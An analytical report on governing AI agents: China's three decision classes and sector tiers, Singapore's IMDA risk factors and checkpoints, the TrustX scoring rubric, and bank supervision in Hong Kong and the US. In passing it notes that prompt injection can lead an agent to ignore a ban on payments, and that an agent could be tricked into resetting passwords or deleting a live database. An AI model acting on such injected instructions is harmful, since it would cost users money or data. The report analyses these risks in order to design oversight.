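Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation of the Opinions, which define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The "and" could matter, because a maker might argue that a product without memory or the ability to act isn't an agent. The Chinese original, which the newsletter Sinocism printed beside an English version, also joins the five abilities with "and". But elsewhere the Opinions refer to "agents" that interpret medical scans or draft treatment plans, so officials probably don't mean to apply the definition that strictly.

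The Opinions sort decisions into three classes:

- decisions reserved for the user
- decisions that need the user's authorisation
- decisions the agent may make by itself

Users keep the right to know what an agent does autonomously and have the final say over it. The agent must not exceed what its user has authorised. The Opinions call for clear boundaries between the classes but give no examples. Geopolitechs points out that this leaves practical questions open, such as whether an agent may delete files, email customers or approve loans.

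A separate passage sorts agents by sector. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the cyberspace authorities and the relevant sector regulators decide which uses to permit and apply measures such as filing (submitting details of a product to the authorities), testing and recalls. In lower-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work, firms assess their own compliance and report information, and the authorities rely on platforms and industry bodies for much of the supervision.

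This passage names no sensitive sectors. The Opinions mention healthcare, transport, media and public security together, but only as fields where the government supports mandatory technical standards. Geopolitechs expects agents in finance, healthcare, government services and the courts to face the stricter treatment. That forecast is sensible, but the agencies haven't committed to it.

### Legal status and the date of 15 July

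Some accounts mistakenly give 15 July 2026 as the date the Opinions became binding. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms that a different document, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, came into force that day. Those measures regulate human-like companions. For the Opinions, Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, records only their adoption on 8 May.

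The mix-up is understandable, because the three agencies behind the Opinions also helped to issue the companion rules, and Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, groups both documents among the regulatory developments of July 2026. The word "agent" may have added to the confusion. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that shortly before 15 July, ByteDance and Alibaba responded to the companion rules by moving to disable human-like custom "agents" in their Doubao and Qwen apps.

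The Opinions are a policy document, and Xinhua's English-language *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them "guidelines". They contain no effective date or penalties, and most of their provisions tell agencies and companies to explore, support or develop something. An agency that wanted to fine a firm over its agent would need to rely on a separate law.

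They may still carry weight. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the lawyer Wang Xinrui thinks they are aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms, which need rules for pilots and infrastructure. A state-owned bank may well treat them as instructions. Wang expects narrow laws on typical risks to follow.

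The Chinese authorities are more exact in the companion rules, which are binding law and set numerical thresholds that the Opinions lack. Latham & Watkins report that providers must submit a safety assessment before launching a human-like service and again on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

### One agent, three kinds of decision

Most of the schemes for agents described so far give each agent one grade. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, for example, assigns the whole agent to one of five levels. Under the Chinese approach, a single household assistant could make decisions in all three classes:

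| Decision | Plausible class |
|---|---|
| Compare the prices of washing-up liquid | Agent alone |
| Order a bottle for three euros | User's authorisation |
| Sign a two-year loan agreement in the user's name | Reserved for the user |

These placements are guesses, since the Opinions contain no such list. But they show the main attraction of sorting decisions, which is that strict treatment applies only when the agent does something serious.

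Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool requests a day, and 0.8% of them are irreversible, the share Anthropic found among its customers' requests. At 30 seconds per request, a person would need more than eight hours to check them all, but only four minutes to check the eight irreversible ones. The person may also pay more attention to a shorter list, since reviewers in Anthropic's approval experiment became less vigilant as requests piled up.

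The agent's software has to classify each decision before carrying it out. This is easy for a tool that only makes payments but much harder for one that runs code, since a single script can read one file, change another and delete a third. If the software treats the whole script as one decision, it has to apply the strictest class that any line requires, and a line's effect may not be clear until the line runs.

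Decisions that look harmless individually, such as reading an email and then loading an image from the web, can also leak data when combined. Meta's Rule of Two is designed to detect such combinations, which a decision-by-decision scheme would miss.

The Chinese classes also depend on the user, who may not be the person at risk. If a bank uses an agent to reject loan applications, the bank is arguably the user and can authorise thousands of rejections, while the applicants have no say. The sector rules could protect them, but only if regulators put lending on the sensitive list.

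Duties such as filing and recall make sense for a product but not for a single decision, so the Opinions need both kinds of tier. The class of a decision determines who makes it, and the sector determines how closely the state supervises the product.

### Bright lines without their contents

Several parts of the Opinions could work as bright-line rules once somebody filled them in:

| Provision | What is fixed | What is open | Who could fill the gap |
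|---|---|---|---|
| Decision classes | Their number and general meaning | Which decisions belong in each | Developers at first, then standards bodies and courts |
| Sensitive sectors | Stricter treatment | Which sectors, and which uses in them | Cyberspace authorities and sector regulators |
| Filing, testing, recall | The types of measure | Deadlines, tests and grounds for recall | The same regulators |
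| Lower-risk fields | Two examples | Where office work ends | Firms, platforms and industry bodies |
| Limit on exceeding authorisation | The agent must stay within it | How specific it must be | Whoever writes the consent screen |

A published list of sectors would be easy to apply, although firms would dispute borderline cases. For example, an agent that schedules hospital staff does office work in what would probably be a sensitive sector. There is also no default for agents that fit neither description, such as one that manages a warehouse, so their makers can reasonably assume the lighter treatment until told otherwise.

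In Kaplow's terms, the three decision classes are currently a standard, because most of their content will come later. Until then, each developer decides whether its agent may send an email without asking. Two competing assistants could treat the same action differently, and both developers could say they were following the Opinions.

The agencies may also have mixed motives when they choose the sensitive sectors. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official presents the Opinions as a way to carry out the national "AI+" policy, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027. The Opinions promote agents in 19 areas, including credit approval, medical diagnosis and court work. A long list of sensitive sectors with slow approvals would make the adoption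 target harder to meet.

### Authorising everything at once

The middle class of decisions, those that require the user's authorisation, is the easiest to get around. The Opinions don't require a separate authorisation for each decision or limit how long one lasts. A company could show new users one screen asking them to let the agent "make purchases, send messages and manage files on my behalf". After one click, the agent could treat every purchase as authorised, and in practice the middle class would merge with the class of decisions the agent may make alone.

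The ban on exceeding the user's authorisation encourages this kind of gaming, since an agent is less likely to exceed a broad permission than a narrow one. The user's final say offers some protection, but it may come too late if the user learns about a transfer after the money has gone. A permission can also remain in force after the maker replaces the underlying model a few months later, even though the user agreed to a different agent.

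Reserved decisions are the only ones that broad consent can't move out of their class, because the user isn't supposed to delegate them at all. Regulators who want a firm minimum could therefore start by listing a few reserved decisions, much like the statutory list that Hacker and Holweg propose.

For the middle tier, *Authorization you build*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, recommends that each approval cover "one exact effect" and never a goal. It also recommends that the software check the circumstances again just before acting and keep a receipt. If a programmer approves the deletion of a test database and a colleague then reassigns its name to the live database, the second check should stop the agent from deleting the live one.

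*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu and Zhu, 2025), a proposal by two Alibaba employees, is closer to what a regulator might need. It sets out a technical framework for delegating actions to an agent in a verifiable and fine-grained way. With records from such a framework, an inspector could compare what a user permitted with what the agent did. It is a working draft, not a finished internet standard, and the Opinions don't require anything similar.

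If users have to approve every exact effect, the problem of people clicking without reading returns. A workable compromise might let one authorisation cover many decisions within limits on total value, recipients and time. For example, a user could allow an agent to spend up to 100 euros a month at three named shops for six months. A regulator could require such limits through a bright-line rule that applies to the permission rather than to the agent's design.

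### Standards, pacts and court guidance since May

Authorities and companies have filled in some technical details since May. On 26 June the market regulator released China's first national standard on connecting agents. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the standard has seven parts, covering matters such as identity codes and tool use, and aims at a single identity system for all agents. This could help inspectors, since websites could reliably identify few of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined. But knowing which agent made a payment doesn't settle whether the agent needed permission to make it.

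A standard that sorts agents by risk may come later. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report from TC260, an important Chinese standards body. The report identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight standards. TC260 gives priority to six of these standards over the next one to two years, including one on classifying the security of agent applications. AI Safety in China expects a general framework standard to come first.

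Industry groups have made voluntary commitments. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) covers a July agreement on personal information. In November, 20 organisations led by a research institute under the industry ministry launched a broader convention, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent took part. The convention's eight measures include trust systems, security and user protection, but also faster deployment of agents in industry. They are too general to settle whether an agent may pay a bill unprompted.

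Courts may fill some of the gaps after something goes wrong. Yicai Global's *China’s Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026) reports that the court released its first document on AI disputes in September. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it is at fault. The official commentary adds that greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. A company that lets its agent make payments alone might therefore be held to a stricter standard than one whose agent asks for approval first. That gives firms a reason to limit what they put in the autonomous class, even before regulators define it.

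No agency appears to have published a list of sensitive sectors under the Opinions or announced a filing or recall based on the Opinions. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this year's tougher AI enforcement to content-labelling requirements and new sector-specific rules.

### Comment in China and abroad

Much of the published commentary explains the Opinions but says little about the decision classes. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) calls the Opinions a typical top-down approach. Geopolitechs describes the attitude behind them as "deploy first, govern along the way", which helps explain why they describe 19 areas for agents in some detail but leave the boundaries of the decision classes for later.

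Chinese lawyers disagree about how much the law should fix in advance. In April, legal scholars at Nanjing University proposed a short AI law that names high-risk fields, including employment, finance and healthcare, and covers systems with certain capabilities that could cause systemic risk. In the same month, two articles in state media argued against a unified AI law because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. The Opinions avoid that rigidity but give firms little basis for planning.

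Geopolitechs also reports that many Chinese experts consider American fears of runaway agents overstated, because people can impose hard limits through computing quotas, credit ceilings and access permissions. Credit ceilings enforced by a bank probably work well, but access permissions look less dependable after the break-ins of summer 2026.

### The four test agents

| Agent | Class of its main decisions | Sector treatment | What the Opinions leave open |
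|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Probably needs authorisation | Probably lighter | Whether one permission covers every order |
| Coding | Could be any of the three | Depends on the company's industry | How to classify a script that does several things |
| Advice-only | The nurse or patient decides | Probably strict | Whether healthcare is a sensitive sector |
| Payment | Probably needs authorisation | Unclear | Whether paying suppliers is office work or finance |

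The shopping agent would work well if its owner could approve a budget once. The Opinions encourage the use of agents in online shopping, so officials are unlikely to want owners to have to approve every small purchase. But the approval would have to limit total spending as well as the size of each order.

The Opinions also encourage software-engineering agents but do not specify which commands need approval. The same coding agent might need filing and testing at a power company but only self-assessment at a design studio. That difference makes some sense, although the agent could still cause the studio to lose all its files.

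Sorting decisions into tiers places no limits on the advice-only agent, because a person formally makes the decision even if they always follow the recommended dose. Any protection would have to come from the sector rules. The Opinions promote medical agents and support mandatory standards for healthcare, so filing and testing requirements seem likely, but a developer can't yet be sure.

The payment agent's approval button seems to meet the requirements of China's middle tier, whether or not the employee reads the transfers, though it wouldn't change the agent's status under the EU's trading rules. If the "user" is the company itself, the button might not even be needed, because the finance director could authorise all future supplier payments with one signature.

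## Factor-by-factor assessment: Singapore's framework and a scoring rubric

China's agencies created three classes of decision but did not specify which decisions belong in each. Singapore's guidance on agents has no classes. It gives companies a list of factors to weigh and lets them decide how much oversight each agent needs, which makes it about as pure an open standard as exists for agents.

Singapore launched the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the framework and issued version 1.5 in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, although Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations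 remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

### What a firm has to weigh

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) treats risk as a combination of impact (how bad a failure would be) and likelihood. Each factor comes with a pair of contrasting examples:

| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error in the domain | Impact | Summarises internal meetings | Executes financial transactions |
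| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data |
| Ability to change systems | Impact | Reads a database | Writes to it |
| Reversibility | Impact | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the firm |
| Access to external systems | Both | Uses an internal knowledge base | Browses the open web |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step |
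| Task complexity | Likelihood | Lists action points from a meeting | Applies a subtle data-sharing policy |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | The firm built the agent | A vendor reveals little about it |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent works through a sequence | Several agents decide together |

The last two were not in the version that IMDA published in January. The agency also expanded some older entries. For example, it now warns that an action may be hard to reverse if it creates a contract or completes a sale. These changes came within four months, so a firm that assessed its agents in February would have to reassess them.

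Some of the factors are close to capability tests. An inspector can tell from an agent's list of tools whether it can write to a database. Other factors, such as tolerance for error, need to be assessed by someone who knows the business.

Combining the factors is harder. IMDA calls the list "non-exhaustive" and provides no weights, score or cut-off. Suppose a hospital builds an agent that reads patient records, follows a fixed procedure and can't change anything. It looks risky on two factors and safe on at least three, and the framework has no method for turning that into a decision. Diver found the same weakness in lists of factors for retiring pilots.

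The firm's last step is to decide whether the risk that remains after precautions is tolerable. That makes sense when the risk is to the firm's own files, but it is less satisfactory when patients or customers would be harmed, because the firm is then deciding how much risk other people should accept.

### Limits and checkpoints

Once a firm has chosen a use for an agent, IMDA wants the firm to set three kinds of limit. The agent should have only the tools and data its task requires. A coding assistant that has up-to-date documentation may not need web search, and removing the search tool closes a route for prompt injection. For routine work, the agent should follow a written procedure instead of inventing its own. The firm should also be able to take the agent offline, and should run risky tasks such as code execution in a contained environment.

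IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. An attacker might get an agent to ignore an instruction not to make payments, but can't make it use a payment tool that the system blocks. Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and should normally have no more authority than the person who authorised it.

Firms should then decide where a person must approve the agent's work. IMDA suggests four kinds of checkpoint:

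- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything the user specifies, such as purchases above a certain amount

The second item is almost a bright line. Read literally, it would require a person to approve every purchase the shopping agent makes, however small. But IMDA also describes a looser arrangement in which the agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. It concedes that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale, so a firm could defend either reading.

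The framework is more useful on the quality of approvals. It recommends that requests be short and make the risk clear, and that firms train reviewers and audit their decisions. Version 1.5 adds that firms can monitor how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond. If an employee approves 300 transfers in ten minutes, they have spent an average of two seconds on each. An inspector could get that figure from a log alone. An employee could still defeat the measure by leaving each request open for a minute before approving it.

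### Two companies, two sets of tiers

Since the framework has no tiers, companies that want them have to make their own. IMDA includes two examples, and they look quite different.

Dayos, a Singapore software company, replaced its internal IT request system with an agent. Before launch, the company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

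| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Diagnosing failed connections, correcting data mappings | The agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | People only |

Dayos sorts tasks instead of whole agents, as the Chinese Opinions do with decisions. This lets the company use the same agent for routine work and exclude it from the most dangerous tenth of tasks. But a task's tier can depend on how it is labelled. Granting an access request usually means changing someone's permissions, so the same job could arguably belong in tier 1 or tier 3. Dayos also considers every tier 1 action reversible. A password reset is reversible in the narrow sense that someone can reset the password again, but if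 a thief has tricked the agent into resetting a manager's password, a second reset won't recover the stolen files.

The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts agents by five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle get an AI impact assessment, and those at the top get a technical design review and, where appropriate, testing. MSD applies a simpler rule to agents built into other companies' software. By default, these agents may act only within that software, and MSD doesn't try to assess the risk of each possible connection.

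Both schemes seem reasonable for the companies that designed them, but a regulator couldn't compare their results. Dayos' middle tier has no obvious equivalent at MSD. If a law required outside testing of "high-risk" agents and left firms to apply Singapore's factors, two firms running the same product could reach different answers in good faith. Firms have little reason to understate risk in a voluntary assessment now, but they would if the result triggered expensive duties.

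### Turning factors into numbers

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, from July 2026, contains a rubric meant to make such assessments repeatable. Liu, Saxena and Asthana, who developed it at the Responsible AI Institute, divide risk into twelve dimensions and score each from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The last column shows their scores for a typical transaction agent, the kind companies use for purchasing, payments or claims.

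| Dimension | Scores 1 | Scores 3 | Transaction agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | No real-time oversight | 2 |
| Decision scope | Decisions about one task | Enterprise-wide decisions | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Full authority to execute transactions | 1 |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party systems | 1 |
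| Blast radius | One user | The whole enterprise or the public | 1 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 1 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Combines no data | Draws inferences or combines sessions | 1 |
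| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external routes | 1 |

The scores total 15, an average of 1.25, which puts the agent in the medium tier. Its owner would need controls such as a kill switch and closer monitoring, but not the outside validation and regulatory reporting of the high tier. A test for agents that "execute transactions" would put every such agent in the strict tier, so the rubric seems to correct the test's over-inclusion.

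The result depends on a doubtful score, though. An agent that makes payments gets 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise, although the rubric reserves 3 for "full transaction execution authority". Changing that score to 3 would raise the total to 17 and the average to 1.42, which would move the agent to the high tier. Two other scores are also lenient, because most purchases involve another company's systems and IMDA lists payments among its examples of irreversible actions.

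One could defend a lower score for an agent with a spending cap, since its authority isn't "full". But the middle score is for agents that create or modify content, which doesn't describe a small payment very well. The rubric has eleven more questions than the one-line test but, read literally, puts most transaction agents in the same tier.

### Why the average hardly matters

A simple average could hide a severe risk. An agent that scores 3 for reversibility and 1 for everything else averages 1.17, the same as TrustX's example of a harmless-looking assistant that answers questions from company documents.

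TrustX avoids this with what it calls a "critical dimension" approach. An agent is in the high tier if it scores 3 on any dimension or if it is at the highest of five autonomy levels, where its user can only observe it. It is in the medium tier if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. It is in the low tier only if every score is 1.

Under these cut-offs, the average never changes the result. An agent that averages 1.5 must have scored at least 2 on one dimension, and a single 2 already puts it in the medium tier. Apart from the separate check on autonomy levels, an agent's tier depends only on its highest score. The average does show whether risk is spread across many dimensions.

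This makes the rubric very cautious. Of TrustX's seven example profiles, four are in the high tier, three in the medium tier and none in the low tier. Even a tool that only suggests the next line of code is in the medium tier, because it remembers the current session and can see a company's internal code. The paper addresses the objection that this strictness will discourage useful products, citing software that takes notes during appointments in Britain's health service, and argues that early scrutiny helps good products last. That may be true of a hospital system, but it is a weak reason to apply extra controls to a code-suggestion tool.

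Using the highest score also prevents a firm from offsetting a dangerous feature by adding harmless ones, as it could with an average. But if only one dimension scores 3, the firm can lower the tier by understating that one. TrustX's example of a decision-support system is high-risk solely because it handles regulated data. If its owner described the data as "confidential", the score would fall to 2 and the system would drop to the medium tier. The owner of an autonomous agent with four 3s and the highest autonomy level would have to understate much more to get the same result.

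Some other features, including financial transactions and credit decisions, affect which controls TrustX recommends but not the tier. TrustX gives a team of agents the highest tier of any member, so splitting up the work doesn't lower the team's tier if one agent keeps the dangerous access.

### Would two assessors agree?

A rubric is only repeatable if different people give the same agent the same scores. TrustX acknowledges that users may interpret the dimensions differently, and its paper reports no trial in which several people score one agent. Such a trial would probably find disagreements, since even the rubric's developers depart from its wording in their action-authority score.

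Many companies use a similar method, the risk matrix, which is a coloured grid that combines a rating for likelihood with one for severity. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), a mathematical analysis by Louis Anthony Cox that didn't test any assessors, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix may give the same rating to two risks of very different sizes, so agreement between assessors wouldn't prove that they were right.

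*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS, a standard method for scoring software security flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS uses fixed questions, such as whether an attack requires the victim to do something. The survey found inconsistent answers to some of these questions, even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave different severity ratings for the same flaws. CVSS is older and better documented than any rubric for agents, and its users are specialists, so assessors will probably apply a new rubric no more consistently at first.

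The closest evidence on agents comes from Cihon and colleagues, whose researchers had low agreement about what the AutoGen applications could do. The researchers had the applications' code, which an assessor filling in a form may not have.

Small disagreements between assessors matter more when the highest score decides the tier than when the average does. Suppose an agent deserves no 3s, but an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each of the 12 dimensions. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. Two such assessors would put the agent in different tiers about half the time. One wrong 3 would change an average by at most 0.17, but an average can hide a severe risk that the highest score would reveal.

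A regulator could reduce the problem by letting only a few dimensions put an agent in the high tier on their own, and by defining those dimensions with worked examples. EASA's risk assessment for drone flights is closer to this approach.

### Scoring the four test agents

The table shows where a careful firm might place the test agents using Singapore's factors, and where TrustX's wording would put them.

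| Agent | Risk under Singapore's factors | Sensible limits and checkpoints | TrustX tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Modest: small sums, though it browses the open web | Monthly cap, approval above a set amount | High, because it executes transactions |
| Coding | High: write access and complex tasks | Contained environment, approval before deleting data | High if a mistake could affect the whole company |
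| Advice-only | High: little tolerance for error, patient data | A clinician makes the final decision | High, because of regulated data |
| Payment | High: irreversible payments, invoices from strangers | Approval, with checks on reviewers' response times | High if it counts as executing transfers |

Singapore's factors separate the shopping agent from the other three, which neither a transaction test nor a permission ladder does. They also distinguish the advice-only agent, because IMDA considers the domain as well as the tools. But applying the factors takes judgement, and a firm that wanted a lighter result could emphasise that the advice-only agent never changes anything.

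The TrustX rubric puts all four agents in the high tier on a literal reading. In the earlier cost example, treating every agent strictly was the most expensive option.

The rubric also flags the advice-only agent for the wrong reason, which is that it handles regulated data. If a nurse typed in a patient's weight without a name, that might no longer be true. The agent would still only advise, on one task, for one patient, so most of its scores would be 1. It could drop a tier or two even though its worst mistake could still kill the patient. This could happen because none of the twelve dimensions measures how badly a mistake could hurt one person. Blast radius measures only how many people a mistake could affect.

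The payment agent gets the lowest possible score for autonomy because a person approves every transfer, whether or not they read it. Its maker could also argue that it only prepares content, which would lower its action authority score to 2. If the agent never connected directly to the bank, it might avoid the high tier. Singapore's framework would at least give the same firm a reason to check whether people review the transfers they approve.

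### Banks in Hong Kong and the United States

Banks have more experience than most firms in assessing models one by one, and their supervisors have started to consider agents. In October 2026 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, announced an AI framework based on accountability, resilience and trust, according to Compliance Week's *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI* (2026).

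In November, the HKMA's chief executive, Eddie Yue, announced an expert group on agentic finance and a discussion paper to collect the industry's views, according to Now財經's *【金融科技周】陳茂波:金融機構需承擔AI代理監管責任*. At the same event, Hong Kong's financial secretary, Paul Chan, said that agents may carry out tasks but financial institutions keep the regulatory responsibility. The HKMA has also launched Project SAGE to explore safeguards for autonomous financial transactions, according to *Know your agent* (Cheng, 2026).

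The discussion paper contains preliminary views and creates no new obligations, according to Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, which summarises graduate student Kerry Thornhill's response. The HKMA proposes telling customers about agents, offering them human help and review, and keeping agents' actions traceable.

Singapore's IMDA lists whether an action can be undone as a factor, but not whether the person harmed can spot the mistake. An invented case in Thornhill's response exposes this gap. A bank requires a monthly income of HK$30,000 for a loan. An applicant earns HK$24,000 in salary and HK$6,000 from a regular contract, but the bank's agent mistakes the contract payments for transfers between her own accounts and refuses the loan. The agent looks safe on reversibility because the bank can easily reverse the refusal. But nobody will reverse it unless the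 applicant can find out which payments the agent excluded.

*Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026) reports that the industry welcomed the HKMA's paper but that smaller banks could struggle with model governance. The cost example suggests why. Assessing 20 agents at 15,000 euros each costs 300,000 euros however many people use them, which is three cents per customer for a bank with ten million customers and three euros for one with 100,000. Small banks could share an assessment if they bought the same agent, but each would still have to check its own data and permissions. A clear rule would save them some of that work, even if it fitted their agents less well.

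TrustX reports that the US Federal Reserve's current guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. It makes the same claim about the older SR 11-7, but that is hard to believe because SR 11-7 dates from 2011. The paper then cites both documents as a reason to treat customer-facing transaction agents as at least medium-risk. Guidance that excludes agents can't determine their tier, so consumer protection law, which the paper also mentions, is a better reason.

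Banks are still responsible for what their agents do, but the exclusion creates a new boundary to argue about. Suppose a bank has an ordinary statistical model for credit scoring and adds an agent that collects the applicant's documents, runs the model and sends the decision. The model on its own would normally fall under the guidance. The bank and its examiners would have to decide whether the guidance still covers the combined system or only the model.
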